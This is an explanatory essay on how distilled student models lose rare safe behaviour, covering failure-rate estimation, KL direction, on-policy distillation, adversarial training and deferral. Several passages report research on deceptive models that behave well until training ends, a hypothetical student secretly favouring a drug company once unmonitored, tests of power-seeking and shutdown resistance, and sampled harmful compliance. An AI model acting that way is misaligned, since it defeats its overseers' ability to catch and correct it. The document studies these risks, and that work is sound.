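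Training on log loss can select the worse student because the loss is very large when a student gives the teacher's answer almost no probability. Suppose a small network can learn only one of two behaviours, and the teacher always gives a single 500-token answer to each input. Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 99.9% of inputs, but on the rest it gives the teacher's answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Its average loss is 0.046 nats. Student B makes a tiny error at every token, which adds 0.00008 nats per token, or 0.04 nats over the whole answer. Training selects B because its loss is lower, even though B departs from the teacher on about 4% of inputs, compared with 0.1% for A.

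B may still be the safer choice, because the Hellinger distance doesn't weigh errors by the harm they do. If A's 0.1% are the patients with weak kidneys, A fails nearly all of them, while B fails about one in 25.

In the worst case, log loss can make training reject the best available student and choose a useless one, because a student's loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to something the teacher does. Rohatgi and colleagues prevent this by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's when they compute the loss. Engineers can easily do the same in distillation, where they have the teacher's probabilities, but the error can still grow with sequence length.

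They also prove that no method based on a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth in general. But the best student's error in their example is 2^(−*H*) for a sequence of *H* tokens, which is negligible at *H* = 500 even after multiplying by 500, so the example proves little about how bad the problem is for real students. A method that compares whole sequences avoids the growth, but it takes too much computation to be practical. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* describes a later result in which ordinary cross-entropy also avoids the growth when the error measure is KL divergence, but the student may need more data, depending on how far its probabilities can differ from the teacher's.

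Reversing the KL divergence gives a stronger guarantee, because an outcome that is impossible for one system is also impossible for any system at a finite divergence from it, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a bound in this direction, but only for an imitator that gives the demonstrator's true behaviour enough weight from the start. A student too small to represent that behaviour can't meet this condition.

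### Inputs that differ from the transfer set

These bounds apply to inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. Suppose a hospital moves the prescription checker to its kidney clinic, where dangerous cases make up one input in 100 instead of one in 10,000. A student that approves the dose in every such case erred on 0.01% of the transfer set and now errs on 1% of inputs.

If no kind of input is more than *r* times as common in use as in the transfer set, the average loss in use is at most *r* × ε. For the clinic, *r* is about 100, so a loss of 0.01 nats on the transfer set could rise to 1 nat in use, which allows bad answers on 63% of inputs. If an input appears in use but never in the transfer set, *r* is infinite and the bound no longer limits the loss in use.

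Such changes can be deliberate. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that attackers can cause the rare inputs on which a model behaves very badly to occur much more often. New situations also arise without an attacker. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

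### What a clean test proves

Testing the student directly can give a much better upper limit on its failure rate. If the student fails at a rate *r*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. At any higher rate the chance is smaller, so after *n* trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

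If the smaller model answers correctly for 300 kidney patients in a row, the upper limit on its failure rate for these patients is 1%. Engineers needed an average loss of ε = 10⁻⁶ to guarantee the same limit. But a random sample would need about 3 million inputs to include 300 kidney patients. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would require correct answers for 3 million kidney patients in a row.

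The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 300 versions of one patient's record are much weaker evidence than records from 300 patients. Somebody has to recognise the bad answers, and the student must behave the same way in the test as it does in use.

A test that finds no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a safety evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. The 3/*n* rule puts the limit at about 0.11%, which would still allow more than 1,000 failures a day in a system that runs a million times a day. Reichherzer and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write safer code for comparing secret passwords. Both the original model and the retrained one typically passed 2,000 runs without a failure, so a test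 of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped. Detecting the improvement took a few hundred thousand runs.

Testing a model with only one answer per question can also miss a risk, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to be safe. They recorded each model's most predictable answer, then sampled 10,000 random answers to every request.

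| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Rewording the requests also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase them without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A test that uses only one wording can therefore miss most of the risk.

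### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

Engineers can sometimes extrapolate from near misses to rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows a particular bad behaviour. A query may never produce a bad answer in testing and still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one. Engineers can sometimes calculate that chance from the model's token probabilities, without sampling answers.

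They then look at the worst queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. They argue from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, that for large *n*

−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*))

should grow in a straight line with ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have found no bad answers.

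Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

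Forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions in which a model could seek power or resist being shut down. Jones and colleagues varied the model's standing instructions, and their forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average.

Most of the forecasts about dangerous substances estimated the probability of one specific sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. They also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They assumed that later queries came from the same source, so engineers can't use them to predict what happens when the prescription checker moves to the kidney clinic or when attackers adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the extremes, so a forecast may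 still underestimate the worst case.

### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Engineers can also make the failure more common on purpose and then correct for the change. In importance sampling, they draw answers from an altered model that fails more often and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. Three studies from 2026 alter the model in different ways.

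| Study | How it makes failures more common | Rarest failures estimated | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Shifts the model's activations towards harmful answers | About 10⁻⁴, from 500 samples | Access to the model's activations |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reverses the effect of safety training, then goes further | About 10⁻⁵, from about 1,000 labelled answers | The model before and after training |
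| Yang and colleagues | Trains a copy of the model to fail | About 10⁻⁹ | A training signal that points towards the failure |

In a second method, Reichherzer and colleagues measure the failure rate in the altered model, calculate how quickly it is changing, and extend that trend back to the original. In 37 of 41 tests, their estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The method might suit a distilled student if distillation had made the failure rarer, since engineers usually keep the model they started from. Reversing distillation would not help if it had made the failure more common.

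*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the lowest rates, but with small models (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters) and events chosen so that the true probability could be checked, such as whether certain tokens appear. For events rarer than one in 10 million, on average 95% of the estimates for the smaller model were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The method took over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, even counting the training of the altered model.

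Other researchers have found more ways to reduce the computation needed to estimate how often rare failures occur. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix a model's outputs with those of a less safe version. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers with the unaltered model and repeatedly shift computation to the unfinished ones whose internal activations suggest that a failure is more likely.

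The main danger is an estimate that is too low. If the original model can fail in two ways and the altered one reproduces only one, importance sampling will probably miss the other. Reichherzer and colleagues found large errors of this kind when models wrote whole functions, which can go wrong in more ways than a single expression. Parulekar and Liu found that some methods that search for dangerous inputs estimate exactly zero when they find none. They propose a scoring rule that lets evaluators penalize underestimates more than overestimates. When the penalties are strongly uneven, a method that tends to overestimate can score better.

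Most of these methods estimate how often a model fails on an input that engineers have already chosen. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looks for the dangerous inputs, relying on the tendency of failures to cluster. It describes each test problem by a set of adjustable parameters, samples more heavily where failures turn up, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Engineers could vary the age, dose and kidney function of imaginary patients in the same way, and the search would probably soon concentrate on patients with weak kidneys. If kidney function were not one of the parameters, the search could not target those patients.

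## Choosing the loss and the training inputs to keep rare behaviour

If a test reveals that a student approves dangerous doses for patients with weak kidneys, engineers can try to restore the missing warning during training. They can change how they measure the difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, train the student on text it generates, give some inputs more weight, or search for inputs on which the student fails.

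### The direction of the KL divergence

Engineers usually train a student with the forward KL divergence. It averages over the teacher's answers, so it becomes very large if the student almost never does something that the teacher often does. The reverse KL divergence swaps teacher and student in the formula. It therefore averages over the student's answers and heavily penalises the student for often doing something that the teacher almost never does.

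Both are zero for a perfect copy, so the direction matters most when the student can't match its teacher. Suppose a tree has fallen in the middle of a wide road. The teacher drives past it two metres to the left half the time and two metres to the right otherwise, with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres on each side. A car that passes within one metre of the centre hits the tree. The student can produce only a single bell curve of positions, with one centre and one width.

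| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chance of hitting the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the tree, wide enough to reach both paths | 1.4 nats | 11.1 nats | 38% |
| Copies the left-hand path only | 63 nats | 0.7 nats | 0.003% |

Forward KL favours the first student because that student gives some probability to both of the teacher's paths, even though its most likely position is the tree itself. Reverse KL favours the second because it penalises a student only slightly for giving up a safe path. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates this contrast with a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student. For language models, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that forward KL can lead a small student to write things its teacher would rarely write, while reverse KL makes its answers less varied.

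A language model can spread its probability over several separate answers, but it still has to compromise when it can't tell two kinds of input apart. Suppose 5% of a group of patients have weak kidneys, and the teacher gives a warning with probability 99.9% for them and 0.1% for the others. A student that can't tell these patients apart has to use one probability for everybody. Forward KL is lowest when that probability is the average of the teacher's, about 5%. Reverse KL averages the log-odds instead, which gives 0.2%. Neither loss helps the student tell the patients apart, so a student trained with forward KL warns at random and misses 95% of the patients who need a warning, and one trained with reverse KL misses nearly all of them.

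*PolicyAlign* (2026) argues for reverse KL in safety training because avoiding bad answers matters more than covering every good one. That makes sense when the teacher usually responds cautiously. But when the teacher is cautious in only a minority of the cases that the student treats as the same, reverse KL is more likely than forward KL to remove the caution.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that once training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, equals the teacher's entropy plus the remaining divergence. A student whose divergence stays at 0.1 nats per token is therefore 0.1 nats more uncertain than its teacher, and it tends to give the extra probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher. In a toy model, reverse KL usually lowered the student's entropy, but raised it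 when the student had far too much to learn. When Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger Qwen3 models into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, forward KL always raised entropy and reverse KL always lowered it.

### Training the student on its own text

A student trained only on its teacher's text never learns to recover from its own mistakes, so errors can build up over a long task. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on text it generates itself. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

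Suppose a student model that checks prescriptions starts to approve a dose before it has read the blood test. The teacher's probabilities at that point can show the student how to go back and read it. The teacher's own answers would never show this correction, because the teacher reads the blood test first. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade the beginner's own moves.

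Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as older methods did on summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school maths problems. The best divergence depended on the task. For example, reverse KL worked much better for following general instructions, while forward KL did well on maths.

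Thinking Machines Lab first used ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts to bring a student with 8 billion parameters to a score of 60% on a set of competition maths problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%. The result shows how quickly a student can learn, but because the teacher was no larger than the student, it gives little evidence of how much a smaller model can retain.

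### What on-policy distillation still misses

The student generates the answers, but the inputs still come from a fixed set. If that set includes no patients with weak kidneys, the teacher cannot correct the student's answers about them. In a task with many steps, the student's actions create some new situations, but only ones it can reach from the starting points in the set.

Even when the set includes kidney patients, the warning may get very little training signal. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, whose gradient vanishes for tokens that the student rarely produces (*$D^2$-OPD*, 2026). Suppose the teacher warns with 99% probability and the student with a probability of one in a thousand. Reverse KL then pushes up the student's raw score for the warning about 86 times more weakly than forward KL would. If the student's probability is one in a million, the push is about 54,000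 times weaker.

Versions of the method that use less compute can remove the signal altogether. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that score only the token the student generated, or only the few tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability, so a warning that the student never generates does not appear in the loss. *$D^2$-OPD* avoids this problem by using forward KL on the tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. Thinking Machines Lab starts with ordinary distillation, which can add new behaviour, and then uses reverse KL to choose among behaviours the student already has.

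The teacher's guidance also gets worse once the student has gone wrong. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the words that led the student astray, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. If a checker has already written three sentences in favour of a dose, even a careful teacher may give "approved" a high probability as the next word. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that guidance becomes unreliable when the student's text drifts far from what the teacher would write, although a modified loss improved results by 19.8%.

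Concentrating training on a student's failures can make the student less accurate. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 904 maths problems that it couldn't solve reliably. The student's divergence from its teacher kept falling, but its accuracy also fell in all eight configurations they count. The size of the drop is very uncertain, because the main test had only 30 problems and three runs of one configuration changed the score by −20, −7 and 0 points. But the same method raised a weaker student's score on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher given a solution containing an error tends to continue the error instead of correcting it. An engineer who trained a checker only on the kidney patients it got wrong might therefore see the loss fall without the checker giving any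 more warnings.

A much stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that with larger teachers the loss stopped falling early, and students closed only 13% to 47.5% of the accuracy gap. They closed 71% to 77% when the teacher was a further-trained version of the student itself. Li and colleagues report that doing a round of ordinary distillation first can fix a failing run, but it didn't improve the final accuracy in the two cases where Zhao and colleagues tried it. In iterated amplification, the teacher contains copies of the student's predecessor, so it may resemble the student more than a large model resembles a small one, but its answers still depend on thousands of steps that the student doesn't take.

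There is some evidence that students keep safe behaviour better through later training if they learned it by on-policy distillation. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher that learned to be safe during its original training and stayed safe when it was later trained on something else. Its students complied with almost no harmful requests at first, whichever way they had learned from it. After further training on school maths problems, the on-policy student complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, and the student trained on the teacher's own text complied with 15.5%.

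But the on-policy student was trained with reverse KL and the other with forward KL, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the on-policy training or the loss made the difference. The advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful. All of the students were at least as large as the teacher, so nobody yet knows whether a much smaller one would keep as much.

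### Weighting inputs by what is at stake

Engineers can build stakes into the loss by multiplying the loss on each input by a weight that reflects how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a rule applies to a fraction *f* of inputs, saves *s* nats each time and takes *c* bits to store. It clears the student's cut-off λ if its weight is greater than

λ*c* / (*f* × *s*).

The earlier safety rule applies to one input in a million and required a weight above 50. If it applied to only one input in 100 million, the weight would have to exceed 5,000. A single example with that much weight can dominate a training step, so engineers may prefer to show the example to the student more often instead.

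Storing the safety rule displaces 1,000 bits of features that support common abilities, and each of those bits was reducing the average loss by at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The student therefore gives up savings of about 0.0005 nats to store a rule that saves 0.00001. The effect of one such rule would be too small to notice. With a hundred of them, the student would give up savings of at least 0.05 nats, and each further rule would displace more useful features than the last.

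Weighting can also produce too many warnings. If the 5% of patients with weak kidneys are given 50 times the usual weight, the student that can't distinguish them from the rest of the group issues warnings for 72% of the group with forward KL and 96% with reverse KL. It misses far fewer dangerous doses, but doctors who see a warning on most prescriptions may stop reading them.

Changing the mixture of training data is a cruder form of weighting. When Thinking Machines Lab taught Qwen3-8B about the lab's internal documents, the model learned them but became worse at following instructions. The lab then mixed in general chat data, with limited success.

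| Stage of training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

No mixture fully preserved the original skill, not even one made up entirely of chat. On-policy distillation restored most of it without any loss of knowledge. The model had the same number of parameters throughout, so it was large enough to hold both the skill and the knowledge, and the skill was lost because of how training changed the model.

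Weighting makes the most difference when the network lacks the capacity to represent every feature. If a network can fit every training example perfectly, the loss on each one falls to zero, and multiplying it by a weight of 50 leaves it at zero. Weighted and unweighted training can then end with the same network. Byrd and Lipton reported in 2019 that weighting can have little effect in networks large enough to fit every training example.

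A student with spare capacity might memorise the few kidney patients in its transfer set, and then increasing their weight in the loss would not make it warn about a new one. Adding a wider variety of kidney patients would help more. A student that is too small for its teacher is less likely to memorise its examples.

### Searching for inputs on which the student fails

Loss weights can't help with a kind of input that the transfer set doesn't contain. In February 2018, Christiano described adversarial training, verification and transparency as the three methods he relies on to improve worst-case behaviour. He was concerned mainly with "malign" failures, in which a model actively uses its intelligence for a bad end, rather than with honest mistakes.

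In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and engineers train the model on the inputs it finds. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none remain. Christiano supposes that the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds to find. A search lasting 34 years would then find 30 failures, and using the model in the world on a thousand times as many inputs would expose about ten more.

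The goal of verification is to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. This is hard for a complex model, and the proof requires an exact definition of bad behaviour, which nobody can write for something like "misleads the doctor". Christiano suggested using a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer as the definition. A commenter objected that a proof would probably need far more calls to the slow model than training does. Christiano replied that this might not be true of a property that is easy to satisfy.

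Transparency means looking inside the model to see what it is computing. Christiano argued that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that training produces intelligence only in parts of the model that do something on the training inputs. Those parts should therefore be visible during training, even if they haven't yet caused any harm. This argument doesn't help when a model has forgotten a kidney warning, because there is no hidden plan to find. He also warned that repeated training against the failures people can see might leave only those they can't understand.

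Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training deals with inputs that nobody can construct in advance. A model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a particular huge number, which nobody can yet calculate. The searching system can't produce this input, but it can describe it. Hubinger therefore asks it for a description of a kind of situation, α, and penalises the model by

P(α occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α).

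For example, α might be "the hospital has stopped checking the student's work". If this has a 10% chance of happening, and the student would then have a 1% chance of quietly favouring one drug company, the penalty is 0.001. An amplified version of the model estimates both probabilities. It can't observe the student in a situation that hasn't happened, so it has to understand the student's internals well enough to predict what the student would do. The method therefore relies heavily on progress in transparency. One commenter worried that the penalty might merely teach a model to look acceptable. Hubinger replied that the signal has to work only until the point when the model would otherwise have become deceptive.

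### An attempt to eliminate every failure

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. They built a filter for a language model that continues short stories, to block every continuation in which a character suffers a new injury. Contractors searched for injuries that the filter missed. Over three rounds, the researchers added about 19,000 of the resulting examples to the training data and removed the same number of ordinary ones to keep the comparison fair.

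| | Original filter | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with a tool that helps the search | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, and those that remained were usually less blatant. Results on ordinary stories did not measurably change, partly because the original filter already missed so few injuries. Much of that reliability came from a very strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, since the story model could always write another continuation. A prescription checker that questioned a quarter of all safe prescriptions would be a much greater burden.

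Ziegler told the podcast host Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's hopes. He said they measured both kinds of failure because a deceptive model could wait for a clear sign that training is over, which a search for unusual inputs might reveal, or fail at random so rarely that training would probably never catch it. Progress on one measure doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

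Ziegler and colleagues also asked for better ways to measure very low failure rates. The forecasting and importance-sampling methods of 2025 and 2026 partly meet that need. Methods for finding clusters of failures could also supply new training inputs.

### Who finds the rare cases

The main objection to these methods is that somebody must already know the rare cases or find them. Engineers can't give extra weight to kidney patients they haven't identified, and on-policy distillation can't correct answers to questions nobody asks. The cases a search finds depend on where people look. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors tended to find borderline injuries, while the researchers, who had different ideas about how to search, found more blatant ones.

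A stronger teacher can help with the search because it still has the kidney warning that the student lost. Engineers can ask the amplified system to list the conditions that make a standard dose dangerous, have its assistants write cases for each one, and compare the student's answers with the teacher's. The teacher can write 300 kidney cases on request, so engineers don't have to sample millions of prescriptions to find that many. Christiano's hopes for all three of his approaches depend on an overseer much smarter than the model in training, which he hopes amplification can provide.

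The teacher's invented patients may be tidier than real ones, so a student could handle them correctly and still fail in a hospital. The teacher also can't write cases for an exception it hasn't learned, but then it would approve the dangerous dose too, so distillation wouldn't be the cause. The hardest cases to find are those the teacher would handle correctly if they came up but wouldn't include in a list of exceptions. Similarly, an experienced doctor may notice something wrong in a patient's record without being able to say beforehand what to look for.

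## When a student should hand an input to a stronger system

Engineers can keep the amplified system running after training and let the student hand some inputs to it, which they call deferral. They then don't have to list every dangerous case beforehand. The student doesn't have to handle every dangerous prescription itself, but it does have to hand over the right ones.

### Deferring, refusing, abstaining and asking

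A student that doesn't answer a doctor's question may be deferring, refusing or abstaining. If it defers, the amplified system checks the prescription and the doctor still gets an answer. If it refuses, it turns down a request that it shouldn't carry out, such as one for help poisoning somebody, and a stronger system should refuse too. If it abstains, it says something like "I don't know", and the doctor has to decide without an answer. It can also ask the doctor for missing information, such as a recent blood test.

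A stronger system can supply knowledge or reasoning that the student lacks, but not information that nobody has, such as the result of a blood test that was never done. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats abstention as the right response when a question has no direct answer. Passing such a question to a stronger model may only produce a confident guess. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and then clarify them, and concludes that this ability doesn't come automatically with size. When the user's intention is unclear, it makes more sense for the student to ask the user. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a method that picks the question whose answer should reveal most about what the user wants.

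### From Chow's rule to a rule for deferral

The decision rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best policy for a system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. Suppose a system classifies a dose as safe or dangerous, with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and *c* for a rejection. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected penalty is *p* for answering "safe" and 1 − *p* for answering "dangerous". The system should reject when both exceed *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure, and whether it is 88% or 96% sure doesn't change the decision.

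Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. But whoever answers after a deferral may also be wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the next decision-maker's loss and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a program that screens for skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these, the program should answer even when its own prediction is uncertain. Rejection is the special case in which the next decision-maker has the same expected loss on every input.

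For a student and a stronger system, let *e*ₛ and *e*ₜ be their chances of error on an input, *H* the harm of an error and *c* the cost of deferring. If the student answers, the expected cost is *e*ₛ × *H*. If it defers, the expected cost is *e*ₜ × *H* + *c*. It should therefore defer when

(*e*ₛ − *e*ₜ) × *H* > *c*.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule does better when every error counts equally. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for any measure of loss, so a missed warning can count for more than an unnecessary one.

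Suppose the student errs on a prescription with probability 0.001 and the stronger system with probability 0.0001, and deferring carries a penalty of 0.5 in the same units as harm. If an error does harm of 1, deferring reduces expected harm by only 0.0009, so the student should answer. If an error does harm of 10,000, deferring reduces expected harm by 9, so the student should defer. The break-even point is a harm of about 556.

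Difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a student should hand an input to a stronger system. A very hard input may not be worth deferring. If a patient's record lacks a necessary blood test and both systems would be wrong 30% of the time, deferring wouldn't reduce the error rate, however harmful an error would be.

The rule also requires very precise estimates when stakes are high. With a harm of 10,000, the student should defer whenever the stronger system would reduce the chance of error by more than 0.00005. To show directly that a student's error rate is below that level, engineers would need about 60,000 independent trials without a failure. They could instead have the student defer on all inputs in categories where mistakes do great harm, such as questions about drugs whose effective dose is close to a fatal one. Either way, the student or another component has to recognize that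 the stakes are high, and a limited student may fail to do so.

### What deferral costs

If the student runs on every input at a cost of 1, and a stronger system that costs 1,000 times as much runs on a fraction *d* of them, the average cost per input is

1 + 1,000*d*.

| Share of inputs deferred | Average cost per input |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
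| All | 1,001 |

Deferring 0.1% of inputs doubles the cost, and deferring 1% makes it eleven times as high. But deferring rare cases adds little to the cost if the student can pick them out. If one input in 10,000 concerns a patient with weak kidneys, and the student defers only those inputs, the cost rises by 10%. If the student also defers 1% of the other patients by mistake, the cost is about eleven times as high.

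Engineers may set a limit on *d* instead of a penalty for each deferral. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent under mild conditions, because every limit corresponds to some value of *c*. The system should defer the inputs where deferral prevents the most expected harm, up to the limit. The last input that fits sets the cut-off, much as the last feature that fits sets the cut-off for a student's storage.

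Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express all of these costs in dollars, including the cost of waiting. They estimate that an error in a medical diagnosis costs about $333, assuming that about one error in 1,500 leads to a successful malpractice claim of $500,000. With the error chances from the prescription example, deferral would then reduce the expected cost of errors by about 30 cents, so the student should answer if deferral cost 50 cents. But the $333 covers only what a doctor or hospital loses in court and leaves out nearly all of the harm to patients. If engineers used it as *H*, the student would defer far too rarely.

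Zellinger and Thomson also compared using a large model, Qwen3-235B, on its own with using a cascade, in which a smaller model answers first and passes on questions where its confidence is low. They tested both on 250 very hard maths problems. Ignoring waiting time, the large model alone was generally the better choice once an error cost more than $0.10. When waiting cost $10 a minute, it was better only once an error cost more than $1,000.

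One cascade, with Llama 3.1 405B as its first model, did much better. Llama 3.1 405B was worse at the problems than Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at judging whether its own answers were right. The cascade beat the large model alone at prices of up to $10,000 per error. The result is fragile near $10,000, because one more mistake among the 250 problems adds $40 to the average cost of a problem. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, although it had the correct solutions to compare them with.

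These prices suggest that a hospital should probably use the stronger system for every prescription if it can. An amplified system that makes thousands of calls per answer may be too slow or expensive for that, in which case the hospital has to choose which prescriptions to check with it.

### Confidence thresholds and routers

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The student answers if it assigns its top answer a probability above, say, 95%, and defers otherwise. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that no rule does better if the student's chance of being right and its advantage over the stronger system rank inputs in the same order. This happens, for example, when the stronger system is equally reliable on every input.

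A confidence threshold can go wrong when the stronger system is a specialist. If that system is excellent on heart drugs but poor on children's doses, a student that is unsure about both will hand over both. A threshold can also waste money on inputs that nobody can answer reliably, and the student's confidence may be misleading on kinds of input that it didn't train on. A plain threshold also ignores how harmful a mistake would be, so a student that is 99.9% sure about a prescription won't hand it over, whether an error could cause a headache or a death.

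To correct some of these faults, Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on labelled examples and train a small third model to predict where the stronger one will do better. This can work considerably better than a threshold, and it doesn't require changing the student.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses a set of test cases to work out which answers the student can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and the student answers only if one candidate remains. The guarantee is an average over inputs similar to the test cases, so the student can still fail often on rare inputs, as it can when its average loss is low. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the smaller model keeps updating an estimate of whether its answer will be right as it writes, and can stop and call the stronger model before finishing a bad answer.

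A separate router chooses a system before either has answered. This avoids running the student on inputs it would hand off, but the router can't use information from the student's attempt. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that neither routing nor deferral by itself measures how often the accepted answers at each stage are wrong. Engineers have to measure that separately.

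### Training the student to answer and defer together

In joint training, the student learns which inputs to pass on while it learns to answer the rest. Madras and colleagues train the student to minimise the sum of its own loss on the inputs it keeps and the other decision-maker's loss on the inputs it passes on. They tested the method with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, and found that it could make the whole system more accurate or fairer.

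This approach suits a student with limited capacity because the student's own answers affect the loss only on the inputs it keeps. For patients with weak kidneys, it doesn't have to store how to adjust a dose, only enough to recognise these patients and hand them off, which may take far fewer bits. But learning to hand them off must still reduce the loss by enough per bit to stay above the student's cut-off, so engineers have to include the harm of errors in this loss too.

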